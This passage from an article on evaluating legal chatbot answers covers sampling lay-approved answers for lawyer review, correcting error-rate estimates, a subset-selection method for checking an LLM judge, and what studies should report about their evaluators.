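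Lawyers should therefore also read a random sample of the unanimously approved answers. In a sample of 100 they would find about nine errors, which implies about 69 among all 766. Adding the 30 from the doubtful group gives an error rate of 9.9%, close to the true 10%. If the researchers instead pooled the 334 answers that lawyers read, they would get 11.7%, because the doubtful answers have a higher error rate.

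Even if the lawyers find no errors in a sample of 100 approved answers, as many as 3.6% of the rest could still be wrong.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to choose a sample than random selection, at least for measuring agreement. The method draws 20 subsets and picks the one where an LLM judge's agreement with other LLMs is closest to its level on the full set. People then score only that subset. This cut the average error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% compared with random selection. It might work badly for legal answers where all the LLMs share a mistaken view of the law, because their agreement wouldn't show which answers lawyers would dispute.

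### What a study should report about its evaluators

Readers can judge lay scores only if they know how the researchers obtained and checked them. A study should report:

- how many evaluators took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what legal training and experience they had, including the lawyers' fields and jurisdictions
- what the evaluators saw, such as sources, reference answers or AI suggestions, and how long they spent on each answer
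- the exact question they answered, and the rule for combining their scores
- how the researchers chose the answers for the lawyers, and whether the lawyers worked blind
- how well the lawyers agreed with each other on those answers
- detection and false alarm rates for each system and type of error, with the number of answers behind each rate
- results before and after correction, with confidence intervals
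- what happened to answers that were unclear or that the evaluators disagreed about.

A study can report most of this in a few sentences. For example, it might say that lay evaluators flagged 7.5% of a chatbot's 2,000 answers, and that two tenancy lawyers, working blind, found errors in 20 of a random 200. The lay evaluators had caught five of the six internal contradictions among those errors, but only one of the 14 missing exceptions. A reader could conclude that between 6% and 15% of the chatbot's answers are probably wrong, and that lay approval is almost no evidence that an answer includes the exceptions it needs.
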